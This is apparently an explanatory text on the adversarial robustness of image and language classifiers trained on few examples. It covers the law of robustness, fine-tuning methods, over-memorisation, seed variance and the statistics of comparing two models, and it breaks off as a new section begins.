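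With 20 examples, adversarial training makes predictions more stable. The share of inputs on which the adversary can change the answer falls from 34% to 22%. But the error on unaltered inputs rises from 5% to 34%, which outweighs the gain.

In this model, adversarial training is never better than standard training when n is below d − 1, and it does the most harm at intermediate sample sizes. With very few examples, standard training also fails, so adversarial training does less harm.

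A crossover did appear in experiments with photographs. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks pretrained on ImageNet to tell water birds from land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. When the attack was motion blur on the bird, adversarial training slightly raised the error under attack with 20 training pictures and lowered it with 50. An attack that brightened or darkened the bird gave a similar pattern. Standard training reached an error below 10% on unaltered pictures even with the smallest training sets. Early stopping and other common forms of regularization did not remove the effect.

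They found the same reversal when the adversary covered a 2 × 2 patch of a CIFAR-10 photograph. It did not appear when the adversary could change all pixels slightly, with a limit on either the change to each pixel or the overall length of the change, and adversarial training then helped even with few examples. A plausible reason is that much of such an adversary's power comes from the weight a classifier places on uninformative directions, which a directed attack never touches, so training against this adversary tends to reduce that weight.

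For the surveying office, haze resembles a directed attack because it weakens the contrasts that distinguish one land cover from another. The crossover between 20 and 50 pictures applies to two classes and a pretrained network, so the office can't infer from it which side its 500 pictures fall on. The office could find out by training one classifier each way and comparing them on hazy held-out pictures.

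### Why more data helps here and hurts a tight fit

More data lowers adversarial risk in the cloud model, but under the curse of sample size, extra noisy examples make a tight interpolator less robust to perturbations of a fixed size. The results differ mainly because the learners use their examples differently.

The averaging method in the cloud model doesn't fit individual labels, whereas an interpolator has to fit even the wrong ones. If 10% of the labels were wrong, each wrong one would cancel a right one, which would shrink the useful part of the weights from 1 to about 0.8. Compensating would take 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many examples, or about 24 instead of 15 for perturbations of 0.5. More examples would lower the error further.

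The curse takes effect when perturbations are large enough to reach training examples. In the cloud model, two examples from the same class are typically about 390 apart, while changing every value by 0.5 moves an example a distance of only 28. An interpolator could still be fragile there, but the cause would be how it spreads noise over its weights, not nearby training examples.

### The law of robustness

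A model also needs enough parameters to represent a robust function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved how many it takes to fit noisy labels smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Suppose the model has p parameters and n training examples with d input values each, and let σ² now stand for the variance of the noise in the labels. If the average squared training error is at most σ² − a for some a > 0, the model has fitted part of the noise, and with high probability

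$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;C\,\frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where C hides constants and logarithmic factors. Mere interpolation takes about n parameters. A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as the problem grows, takes about nd.

The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that on high-dimensional inputs a smooth function is almost always close to its average value. It holds for normally distributed inputs and for points spread evenly over a sphere, with a typical length of about 1. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify. The parameters must also have bounded size and affect the output smoothly.

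The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the model has to fit them exactly:

1. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Its average can't be close to both +1 and −1, so at least one of the two values is far from the average. By isoperimetry, f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
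2. About half the examples have that label. The examples are independent, so the probability that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. Among N such functions, the probability that at least one fits the data is at most N times as large. It stays tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. Rounding each of p parameters to a fine grid reduces the model class to a finite set of functions, with log N roughly proportional to p. A fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², which is the same as L being at least about √(nd/p).

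The table gives √(nd/p) for a network of 11 million parameters.

| Training set | Examples | Input values | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 3.7 |
| A small CIFAR-10 subset | 500 | 3,072 | 0.37 |
| The office's EuroSAT pictures | 500 | 53,248 | 1.6 |

Random inputs of length 1 are about 1.4 apart in high dimensions. A function that goes from −1 to +1 over that distance needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4, however many parameters it has. The value of 0.37 for 500 CIFAR-10 photographs is below this minimum, so the number of parameters doesn't limit smoothness there. The office's value is close to the minimum and probably too high, since its pictures vary in far fewer than 53,248 independent ways. The law suggests that a larger network could be noticeably smoother only for the full CIFAR-10 set, and even that figure is uncertain because the constant is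 unknown.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A model with nd parameters isn't necessarily smooth. For the network that Paleka and Sanyal trained on 50 points, √(nd/p) is only about 0.17, yet an adversary could change its prediction for practically every point. The law limits how smooth a model can be with the best choice of parameters, but training may produce a much less smooth one.

Smoothness doesn't guarantee useful predictions. Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is nearly the best possible by constructing a function whose n(d + 1) parameters store the training inputs and labels. The function places a smooth bump around each training input. The bump's height equals the label, and it falls to zero at a distance of 1. With 500 photographs of 3,072 values each, this takes about 1.5 million parameters. The function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant, but a typical new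 input is more than 1 away from every training input, so the function predicts zero for it.

Conversely, a large Lipschitz constant doesn't mean a model is fragile on most inputs, because a single steep spot is enough to make the constant large.

The law applies only to models that fit below the noise level. Without label noise, a small model might contain a smooth function that predicts every label perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke point out that, with noise, early stopping can avoid the law by ending training before the model starts to fit the noise. They see Rice and Wong's results as support. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one does not avoid the law, because doing so improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size.

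Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The 60,000 digits have 784 pixels each but vary in far fewer independent ways. If d, the number of such ways, is between 15 and 150, then nd is between about 1 and 10 million. This is closer to the observed network sizes than the number of examples is, but the range is wide, and the experiments measured accuracy under attack rather than smoothness.

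The same reasoning suggested that robust prediction on ImageNet needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. For the office's 500 pictures, the estimate is at most 75,000 parameters, and the classifier has more than 100 times that many.

### From smoothness to robust generalization

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to error under attack on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, make a partial connection for squared error. Suppose a model has Lipschitz constant L and an average squared training error of at most σ² − a. A perturbation of length ε can move its output by at most Lε, so its training error under attack is at most (√(σ² − a) + Lε)². On new data, the error can't be lower than the label noise σ², with or without an attack. The gap between the two is therefore at least

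$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-a}+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

For an exact fit with label noise of variance 0.25, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. A smooth interpolator can therefore look very robust on its training examples but have a much higher error under attack on new ones.

However, the adversary adds nothing to this bound, which is largest when there is no attack (ε = 0). In that case it is the ordinary generalization gap of a model that has fitted noise. The bound therefore shows that low training error under attack is a poor guide to test error, but not that smooth interpolators are fragile.

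More and colleagues then ask how large L has to be. For the class of all functions of a given smoothness, L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), the same rate that Wu, Huang and Zhang proved in 2023 without assuming isoperimetry. For functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on the size of the perturbation and weakens as perturbations grow. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 if the data vary in ten dimensions but only 1.004 if they vary in 3,072, so the bound is informative mainly for low-dimensional data. It also doesn't involve the number of parameters, and the paper contains no experiments.

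### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant suits regression better than classification. A classifier's answer jumps from one class to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The classifier's internal scores do have one, but doubling all the scores doubles the constant without changing any answer. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes.

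They prove a similar law for this measure. It assumes isoperimetry and a finite set of possible classifiers, and it applies when even the best of them makes some errors on new data. If a classifier's training error is clearly below that best possible error, and d is large, its class stability is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set and plays the role of the number of parameters. With p close to n, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order 1/√d, which is 0.018 for d = 3,072. Keeping it constant takes about nd parameters, as in regression. For classifiers whose parameters vary continuously, von Berg and colleagues prove a version that divides the average gap between scores by the Lipschitz constant of the scores.

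To test the theory, they trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at widths from 128 to 2,048 neurons, until training accuracy reached at least 99%. They then attacked each test input and recorded the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the network's prediction. The average perturbation size grew with width and eventually levelled off. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Weight size, a more traditional measure, tracked test accuracy much less closely than perturbation size did.

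The fully connected networks classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, so their adversarial risk was at least about 50% at every perturbation size. Class stability is limited evidence of robustness here because it measures how hard an answer is to change, whether or not the answer is correct. A wrong prediction far from the decision boundary raises the average distance. Wider networks also had higher test accuracy, so the experiments don't separate the effect of width on robustness from its effect on accuracy.

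The attacks add some uncertainty to the measured distances. They can miss the nearest point at which the answer changes, which makes the measured distance too large. When no attack succeeded, which happened mostly with the largest networks, von Berg and colleagues recorded the largest perturbation they had tried, so the recorded distance can be too small.

The benefit of width also depended on the data. On artificial, normally distributed inputs with small variance, the distance rose with width and then levelled off. With larger variance, the distance did not rise steadily, and it fell for the widest networks. Larger variance weakens the isoperimetry assumption, so the change fits the theory, but von Berg and colleagues say confirming this would require tests with more widths and more complex datasets.

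### Parameters for a robust fit around every training example

Another line of theory concerns how large a network must be to fit any set of N examples and also give the right answer everywhere within a fixed distance of each one. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) calls this robust memorization. Memorization here means only fitting the labels, whether or not other examples would have predicted them. The necessary size depends on the robustness ratio ρ, which is the fixed distance divided by half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. At ρ = 1, the regions around the closest two such examples would touch, so ρ must be less than 1.

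The table shows how many parameters are sufficient for ReLU networks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It leaves out the d weights that even a single neuron needs to connect to the inputs.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) |
| Above 1/(5√d) | N d² ρ⁴ |

In the first row, robustness requires no extra parameters, because an ordinary exact fit also requires √N. But with 500 examples of 3,072 values each, the first row only covers ρ up to about 0.000007, and the second up to about 0.004, so a perturbation limit that matters in practice will usually fall in the third row.

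At ρ = 0.5, the formula gives about 300 million parameters for those 500 examples. Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require at least about ρ² min(N, d) d parameters, or 384,000 here, and at least 125 neurons in the first hidden layer. A network of 11 million parameters lies between the two parameter counts, so the theory doesn't determine whether it is large enough. Both counts are for the least favourable arrangement of examples, and a real dataset may need far fewer parameters.

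Even a perfect robust fit protects a model's predictions only near the training examples. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, this was not enough to make an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network robust on test images.

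## Large pretrained models fine-tuned on few examples

The theorems on parameter counts assume that a model learns only from a single training set. In practice, people with few examples usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they take a model that has already learned from a large general dataset and continue training it on their own examples. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 300 examples gives a ratio of about 27 million parameters per example.

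That ratio matters less than it would for a model trained from scratch, because a pretrained model already has most of the useful features. In the earlier linear model of forests and lakes, making a class feature three times as strong speeds up learning as much as using nine times as many pictures. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites measurements on language data in which pretraining likewise had the effect of multiplying the size of the fine-tuning dataset.

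Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to selected weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Linear probing trains only a new final layer, but even that can be enough to interpolate a small dataset. The last layer of ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, so the surveying office could typically fit all 500 of its pictures exactly, including those with wrong labels, by training that layer alone.

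### How full fine-tuning distorts features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explained how full fine-tuning can raise held-out accuracy while damaging features that matter for out-of-distribution data.

Suppose a model must output the sum of the readings from a satellite's two sensors, and pretraining has produced a feature equal to that sum. The model multiplies this feature by a final weight v, which starts at zero because the final layer is new. The second sensor happens to read zero in every fine-tuning example.

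Linear probing changes only the output weight v and ends at v = 1, which is correct for both sensors. Full fine-tuning also changes b, the feature's weight on the first sensor, from its starting value of 1. If gradient descent takes very small steps, b² − v² stays at its initial value of 1. An exact fit requires vb = 1, so training ends at b ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The feature's weight on the second sensor stays at 1 because that sensor reads zero in training and so produces no gradient. The model makes no errors on held-out examples from the training conditions, but its response to the second sensor is 21% too low.

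Stopping early wouldn't help, since v never rises above 0.79 during training. Starting from the linear probe's solution, where v = 1, helps because the error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, no matter when fine-tuning stops. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has lower error than linear probing on data like the training set.

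They then tested image classifiers on ten distribution shifts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for the combined method, which trains the final layer first and then the whole network.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Final layer only | Final layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training set, average of 6 datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of 10 datasets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
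| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| Animals, other subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Satellite pictures, North America | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| Satellite pictures, Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

Linear probing outperforms full fine-tuning only when the distribution shift is large. On CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of the CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%.

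The networks' features moved as predicted, but less clearly than in the two-sensor example. On the animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar subtypes only about 13% farther than those of unfamiliar ones. The early-stopping results support the theory better. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on that data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

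These training sets had 20,000 to more than a million examples. For smaller ones, Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which linear probing sometimes had higher held-out accuracy with very few examples, but full fine-tuning was more accurate on all 11 datasets with more than 30 examples per class. If the office has about 50 pictures per class, it may choose full fine-tuning for its higher held-out accuracy and lose accuracy in other regions.

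### Comparing the methods under attack

Adversarial robustness can also decline while accuracy improves. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and measured both throughout training. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end. As in Peng and Yang's experiment with cars, the best stopping point for robustness came before the best for accuracy.

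To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted a curve for each one, showing the best combinations of accuracy and accuracy under attack it reached during training, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
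| Final layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

LoRA did best of these three on four datasets, though its lead over full fine-tuning was small. Updating only the network's bias terms did better than all three on every dataset, with 0.21 on CIFAR-10, so the number of trainable parameters doesn't determine the ranking. The areas also cover whole training runs, and someone who keeps only the most accurate checkpoint may lose much of the robustness that the areas measure.

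On shifted data, Li and colleagues found the opposite of Kumar's result. They trained on one style of picture from DomainNet, such as sketches or clip art, and tested on the others. Full fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy in the new styles (73%) and linear probing the lowest (61%). On a different version of DomainNet, Kumar and colleagues had found 55.5% for full fine-tuning and 79.7% for linear probing. The two groups used different pretrained networks, and linear probing should do better in theory only when the pretrained features already suit the task. That could explain the conflict, but neither group tested it. Li and colleagues also report the peak accuracy during training, which hides any later decline.

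For language models, LoRA and full fine-tuning can be about equally accurate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a prompt safety classifier 15 times with each method. Accuracy averaged 84.45% with LoRA and 84.07% with full fine-tuning, which is statistically equivalent to within one percentage point. This comparison of accuracy doesn't show which method gives the more robust classifier.

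### Over-memorisation

A language model's probabilities can deteriorate during fine-tuning while its answers stay as accurate as before. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, call this over-memorisation. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on worked solutions from MetaMathQA, a collection derived from two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. On test problems they measured the accuracy of the final answer and the perplexity of a reference solution,

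$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reference solution, and p is the probability that the model gives each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the reference solution becomes less probable.

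Perplexity can rise without accuracy falling because many problems have several valid solutions. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to starting with one valid method and 40% to another. Long training on solutions that use the first method might change these probabilities to 99% and 1%. If the reference solution uses the second method, the perplexity of that step rises from 2.5 to 100, but the model still gets the right answer with the first.

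The learning rate affected how soon test perplexity began to rise. With 100,000 training solutions and a LoRA learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, test perplexity fell at first and then rose within ten passes over the data, while accuracy stayed stable. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rise came later, and after 20 passes perplexity had reached 16 while accuracy was still above 70%. At 2 × 10⁻⁶, the model had not memorised the training set after ten passes.

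Ruan and colleagues saw the same pattern with 5,000 and 30,000 solutions, and with two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, perplexity rose more in the larger ones. Full fine-tuning led to higher perplexity than LoRA, and applying LoRA to more of the weight matrices also increased perplexity.

The smallest dataset had 300 training examples from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Between the second and tenth training passes, test perplexity rose from 4.51 to 40.53 and accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would also average 25%. The result shows that perplexity can rise ninefold on a small dataset, but not that a model with useful accuracy would stay accurate as perplexity rises.

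Ruan and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one LoRA run on the 100,000 solutions to see what harm the rise in perplexity does. The later checkpoint's test perplexity was about 4.5 times as high.

| Measure | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Same problems with a neutral sentence added, average of four sentences | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy on six test sets from other sources | 60.2% | 58.1% |
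| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.145 | 0.204 |

The added sentences were harmless openings, such as a statement that the problem would be worked through together. They lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.0 for the later one. The later checkpoint did worse with all four sentences, but GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about ±2.3 points.

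Nearly half of the decline on the six other test sets comes from one set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests many answers were in a form the scoring did not recognize. The later checkpoint did better on another of the six. The evidence consistently points to lost robustness, but the effect is modest.

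Selecting a checkpoint by perplexity does not reliably improve accuracy on unfamiliar test sets. With LoRA, the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity scored 70.6% on these sets, compared with 67.9% for the one with the highest validation accuracy, but with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, both scored 65.5%. Ruan and colleagues had more success averaging the weights of the third and tenth checkpoints, which raised accuracy to 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six other test sets. They inferred memorisation from the model's fit to its training solutions, not from memorisation scores.

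### Equal scores from different seeds

Copies of a pretrained model start with the same features but can still learn different rules when fine-tuned with different seeds, which is another example of underspecification. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs.

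McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The pilot called the nurse" does not imply "the nurse called the pilot", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. This happened because few training examples distinguished the two rules, not because there were too few examples overall. The training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 sentence pairs.

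*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which the copies that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the training loss. The loss is higher between basins, so further training on the same data would probably not turn one kind of copy into the other.

On small datasets, the random seed can also affect held-out accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After removing the variation due to the choice of test examples, the paper estimates standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08, so most of the larger model's variation reflected real differences in accuracy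 between runs.

Some of these differences come from runs that fail outright. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. On one task with about 2,500 training pairs, average accuracy was 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. These figures would result if three runs scored near 85% and two near 47%, which is about the level of guessing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, yet two of the fine-tuned models still disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average.

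Poor hyperparameter settings can cause runs to fail or results to vary widely between runs. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, changing only the learning rate reduced the standard deviation across LoRA runs from 1.99 to 0.65 points. There is less evidence for the largest models because fine-tuning them many times is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes comparisons across several seeds as rare and uses three seeds itself.

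### Reworded prompts

A language model's answer can also depend on how the instruction is phrased. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) measures whether fine-tuning with one fixed instruction reduces that dependence. Choi used LoRA to train models to label 10,000 pairs of a search query and a passage as relevant or irrelevant, then tested each model with ten paraphrased instructions not used in training.

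The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the ten paraphrases. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model ranks passages. Fine-tuned results are averages over three seeds.

| Qwen3 model | Before fine-tuning | Trained with a short instruction | Trained with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
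| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning made the two smaller models much less sensitive to wording. The largest model's sensitivity showed no statistically significant change from its starting value under either training instruction, but the difference between the two instructions was statistically significant. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but uncertain difference between the instructions, and Mistral-7B showed none.

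The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose with either training instruction, so average performance would not have revealed the difference in sensitivity. The effect of the seed also depended on the wording. The scores of three copies trained with the detailed instruction had a standard deviation of 0.0007 under one paraphrase and 0.0202 under another.

A second experiment, on product searches, suggests that part of what a model learns is tied to the instruction used in training. When Choi let the 8-billion-parameter model write out its answers, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5.5 points under the training instruction and by an average of 1.1 points under the other nine instructions, so sensitivity to wording appeared to rise. When he instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, sensitivity fell slightly or hardly changed. The measured robustness therefore depends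 partly on the scoring method.

Other work also finds that ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably reduce prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which standard instruction tuning (fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions) raised average performance but left most of the sensitivity in place. Training for consistency can work better. In *RoParQ* (2025), fine-tuning one model to give consistent answers to paraphrased questions brought its consistency close to that of much larger models.

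### Wrong labels in the fine-tuning set

Pretraining could make wrong labels less harmful by making the true pattern easier to learn. In the forest and lake model with 50 pictures, starting to fit wrong labels takes about 8 times as long as learning the class. If pretraining makes the class feature three times as strong, this ratio rises to about 70. But pretraining may also strengthen the features that distinguish individual pictures. If it strengthens both equally, the ratio stays at about 8.

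The experiments on language models show that wrong labels reduce performance, but not whether this mechanism limits the damage. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* fine-tuned a pretrained text classifier on fewer than 3,000 examples, for only about 160 updates. It didn't measure how well the classifier fitted the corrupted labels, so its results can't show whether the classifier memorised them. The paper also summarises a study by Li and Sen of three model families and three tasks, in which wrong labels reduced performance more than grammatical errors or typos did.

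Wrong answers in the training data can have wider effects in models that write text. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-4o on data with varying shares of incorrect answers. When 10% of the answers were incorrect, the model performed much worse than the original gpt-4o on technical questions and gave more unsafe answers. Subtle errors were especially harmful. Incorrect advice may share a style or tendency that the model can learn, whereas random label flips have no common pattern. The result therefore doesn't show that 10% random noise would harm a fine-tuned classifier as much.

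### What carries over from small networks

Several findings from models trained from scratch also hold for pretrained ones. Copies of a model with equal held-out accuracy can differ widely in robustness, as the BERT experiments and the earlier speech recognition experiments show. Robustness can peak before accuracy during training. Adversarial training can reduce robustness when examples are very few, as it did in the bird classifiers of Clarysse and colleagues, which started from pretrained networks.

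The theorems about linear models apply directly to linear probing if the frozen features satisfy the theorems' assumptions. They bound the effect of changes to the features, but an adversary changes pixels, and a small change in pixels can cause a large change in the features.

Under the law of robustness, only the trainable parameters count towards p if the pretrained weights don't depend on the new examples. For 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, √(nd/p) is 0.37 with 11 million trainable parameters but about 27 with the 2,048 weights of a single-output final layer. A linear probe that fits noisy labels exactly may therefore have to be much less smooth than a fully fine-tuned network. This follows from the theorem's assumptions, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the constant is unknown.

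The claim that wrong labels raise the adversarial risk of fine-tuned models is still an extrapolation. Li and colleagues attacked their fine-tuned networks but did not corrupt any labels, and the language-model studies with wrong answers measured performance and safety rather than adversarial risk. It is also an assumption that a single outlier or rare example affects a fine-tuned model as it does a network trained from scratch. Pretraining may already have supplied many examples of a type that appears only once in the fine-tuning set, in which case the model would depend less on memorising that one example.

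## How to test accuracy and each kind of robustness separately

The surveying office can answer many of these questions about its classifier by running its own tests. Suppose it is choosing between two training recipes, A and B, which differ in architecture and settings. It should first check whether they produce equally accurate classifiers, because otherwise a difference in robustness could reflect a difference in accuracy. Then it should change one thing at a time, first in the training data and then in the test inputs.

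### Establishing that the accuracies match

If each classifier gets 180 of 200 test pictures right, its measured accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 percentage points. The classifiers' true accuracies could therefore still differ by several points.

How many test pictures it takes to detect a difference depends on whether the models share a test set. On separate test sets, each model needs about

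$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

pictures, where p_A and p_B are the true accuracies. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. Telling 89% from 91% takes about 3,500 pictures per model.

When both models are tested on the same pictures, much of the random variation cancels, because a hard picture is hard for both. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for this case. The term in square brackets becomes the variance of the difference between the models on a single picture, d − (p_A − p_B)², where d is the share of pictures that exactly one model gets right. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,000 pictures if d is 5% and about 2,000 if d is 10%.

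Kotawala applied the formula to 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard. The shared-set calculation typically required less than half as many questions as the usual formula for separate sets, but 11 of the 40 differences were still too small to detect with the number of questions available. A common shortcut for shared test sets is to multiply a power calculator's output by one minus the correlation between the models. For three of the five calculators that Kotawala examined, this shortcut gives half the correct number of questions.

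Test pictures that resemble one another, such as a thousand satellite pictures from ten overflights, also provide less information than the formula assumes. On another leaderboard, with 12,032 questions, four of the nine differences between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to distinguish from chance. Accounting for the similarity of questions within a subject raised that number to six.

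The standard significance test for two models on a shared test set is McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends over comparing two separate proportions. It uses only the pictures that exactly one model gets right and tests whether they split evenly between the models. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) recommends the exact version of the test when there are fewer than 25 such pictures. With 200 test pictures and d = 5%, there are only 10, and a significant result would require a split of at least 9 to 1, or an accuracy gap of 4 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes the same point about language benchmarks, where a small test set can reliably reveal only large improvements.

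Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the accuracies match. To test for a match, the office should choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant, before seeing the results. With a margin of 2 points, it can claim a match if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With 200 shared pictures and d = 5%, the interval extends about 2.6 points either way even if the scores are identical, so the office can't claim a match. With about 1,070 pictures, it would have an 80% chance of being able to claim one if the true accuracies are equal.

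That is more than twice the size of the training set. An office that can't label so many pictures should widen the margin and say so in its report.

### Repeating the splits and the seeds

These calculations apply to two trained classifiers. To compare training recipes, the office also needs to account for chance variation between training runs by retraining with different random seeds and different splits of its data into training and test sets.

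Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of randomness affects scores. They varied one source at a time on five learning tasks, usually over 200 runs. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, so changing only the initialization seed misses much of the uncertainty. To measure the two effects separately, *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses one seed for the data split and another for the model, and varies one while holding the other fixed.

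More runs help less than one might expect, because runs on overlapping data tend to be wrong in the same direction. If single runs have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\rho\Big).$$

If runs have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.3, the average of 20 runs has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 if the runs were independent. More runs would not bring it below 1.6. Bouthillier and colleagues use this formula to explain why it helps to randomize as much as possible in each run, which lowers the correlation without extra computation.

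In their simulations, comparing single runs led to false claims of improvement in about 10% of cases with no real difference, and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. They recommend running the two methods, A and B, on the same splits and counting how often A wins. A counts as better if the confidence interval for its chance of winning lies above 50% and extends past 75%. With 50 splits, this rule led to false claims of improvement in about 5% of cases with no real difference, and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

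### Changing the training data

Once the accuracies match, the office can introduce disturbances. Each test produces a curve:

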